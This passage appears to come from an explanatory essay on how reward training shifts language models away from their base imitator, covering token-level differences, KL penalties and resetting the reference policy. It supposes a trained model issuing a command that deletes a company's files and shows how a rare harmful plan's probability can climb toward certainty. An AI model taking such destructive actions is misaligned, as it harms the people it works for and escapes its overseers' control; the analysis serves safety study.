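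These few differences had a large effect. When the original model wrote the answers except for about 8% of the tokens, which the DAPO version chose, accuracy rose from 8% to over 44%, matching the DAPO version. In the reverse test, the original model chose about 10% of the tokens in the DAPO version's answers, and accuracy fell back to about 8%. A small average change per token can therefore come with a very large change in results. Harmful behavior, like correct answers, could depend on only a few tokens.

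Reward training tends to change the start of an answer most. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found the largest differences in the opening tokens, after which the original and reward-trained models largely agreed on how to continue. For one 14-billion-parameter model, reward training added little accuracy beyond what the original achieved when researchers supplied a suitable opening. Most of the silent teacher's KL divergence also came at the start, although the behavior it switched to was useless.

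These results suggest that reward training often selects behavior the imitator could already produce. They come mainly from math problems and from models much smaller than the most capable ones, and they measure common behavior rather than rare harmful actions. A trained model that matches the original imitator on 98% of tokens could still differ from it in rare cases, such as by issuing a command that deletes a company's files.

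How far a model moves from the original also depends on the training method. On 30 hard math problems, *Rebellious Student* (2026) found that two methods left most of a model's predictions close to the original, while a third changed far more of them. *APO* (2025) reports that a model trained without a KL penalty learned faster at first, then got worse as it moved away from the original and forgot earlier knowledge.

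Even developers who keep the penalty may not keep the original imitator as the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference with a recent version of the agent, because otherwise the penalty grows until learning slows. If each stage of training reaches the best policy for its objective, it multiplies each action's probability by exp(reward/λ) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Two stages with λ = 0.1 then have the same effect as one with λ = 0.05, so replacing the reference once and training again raises the probability of the one-in-a-million plan from 2% to 99.8%.
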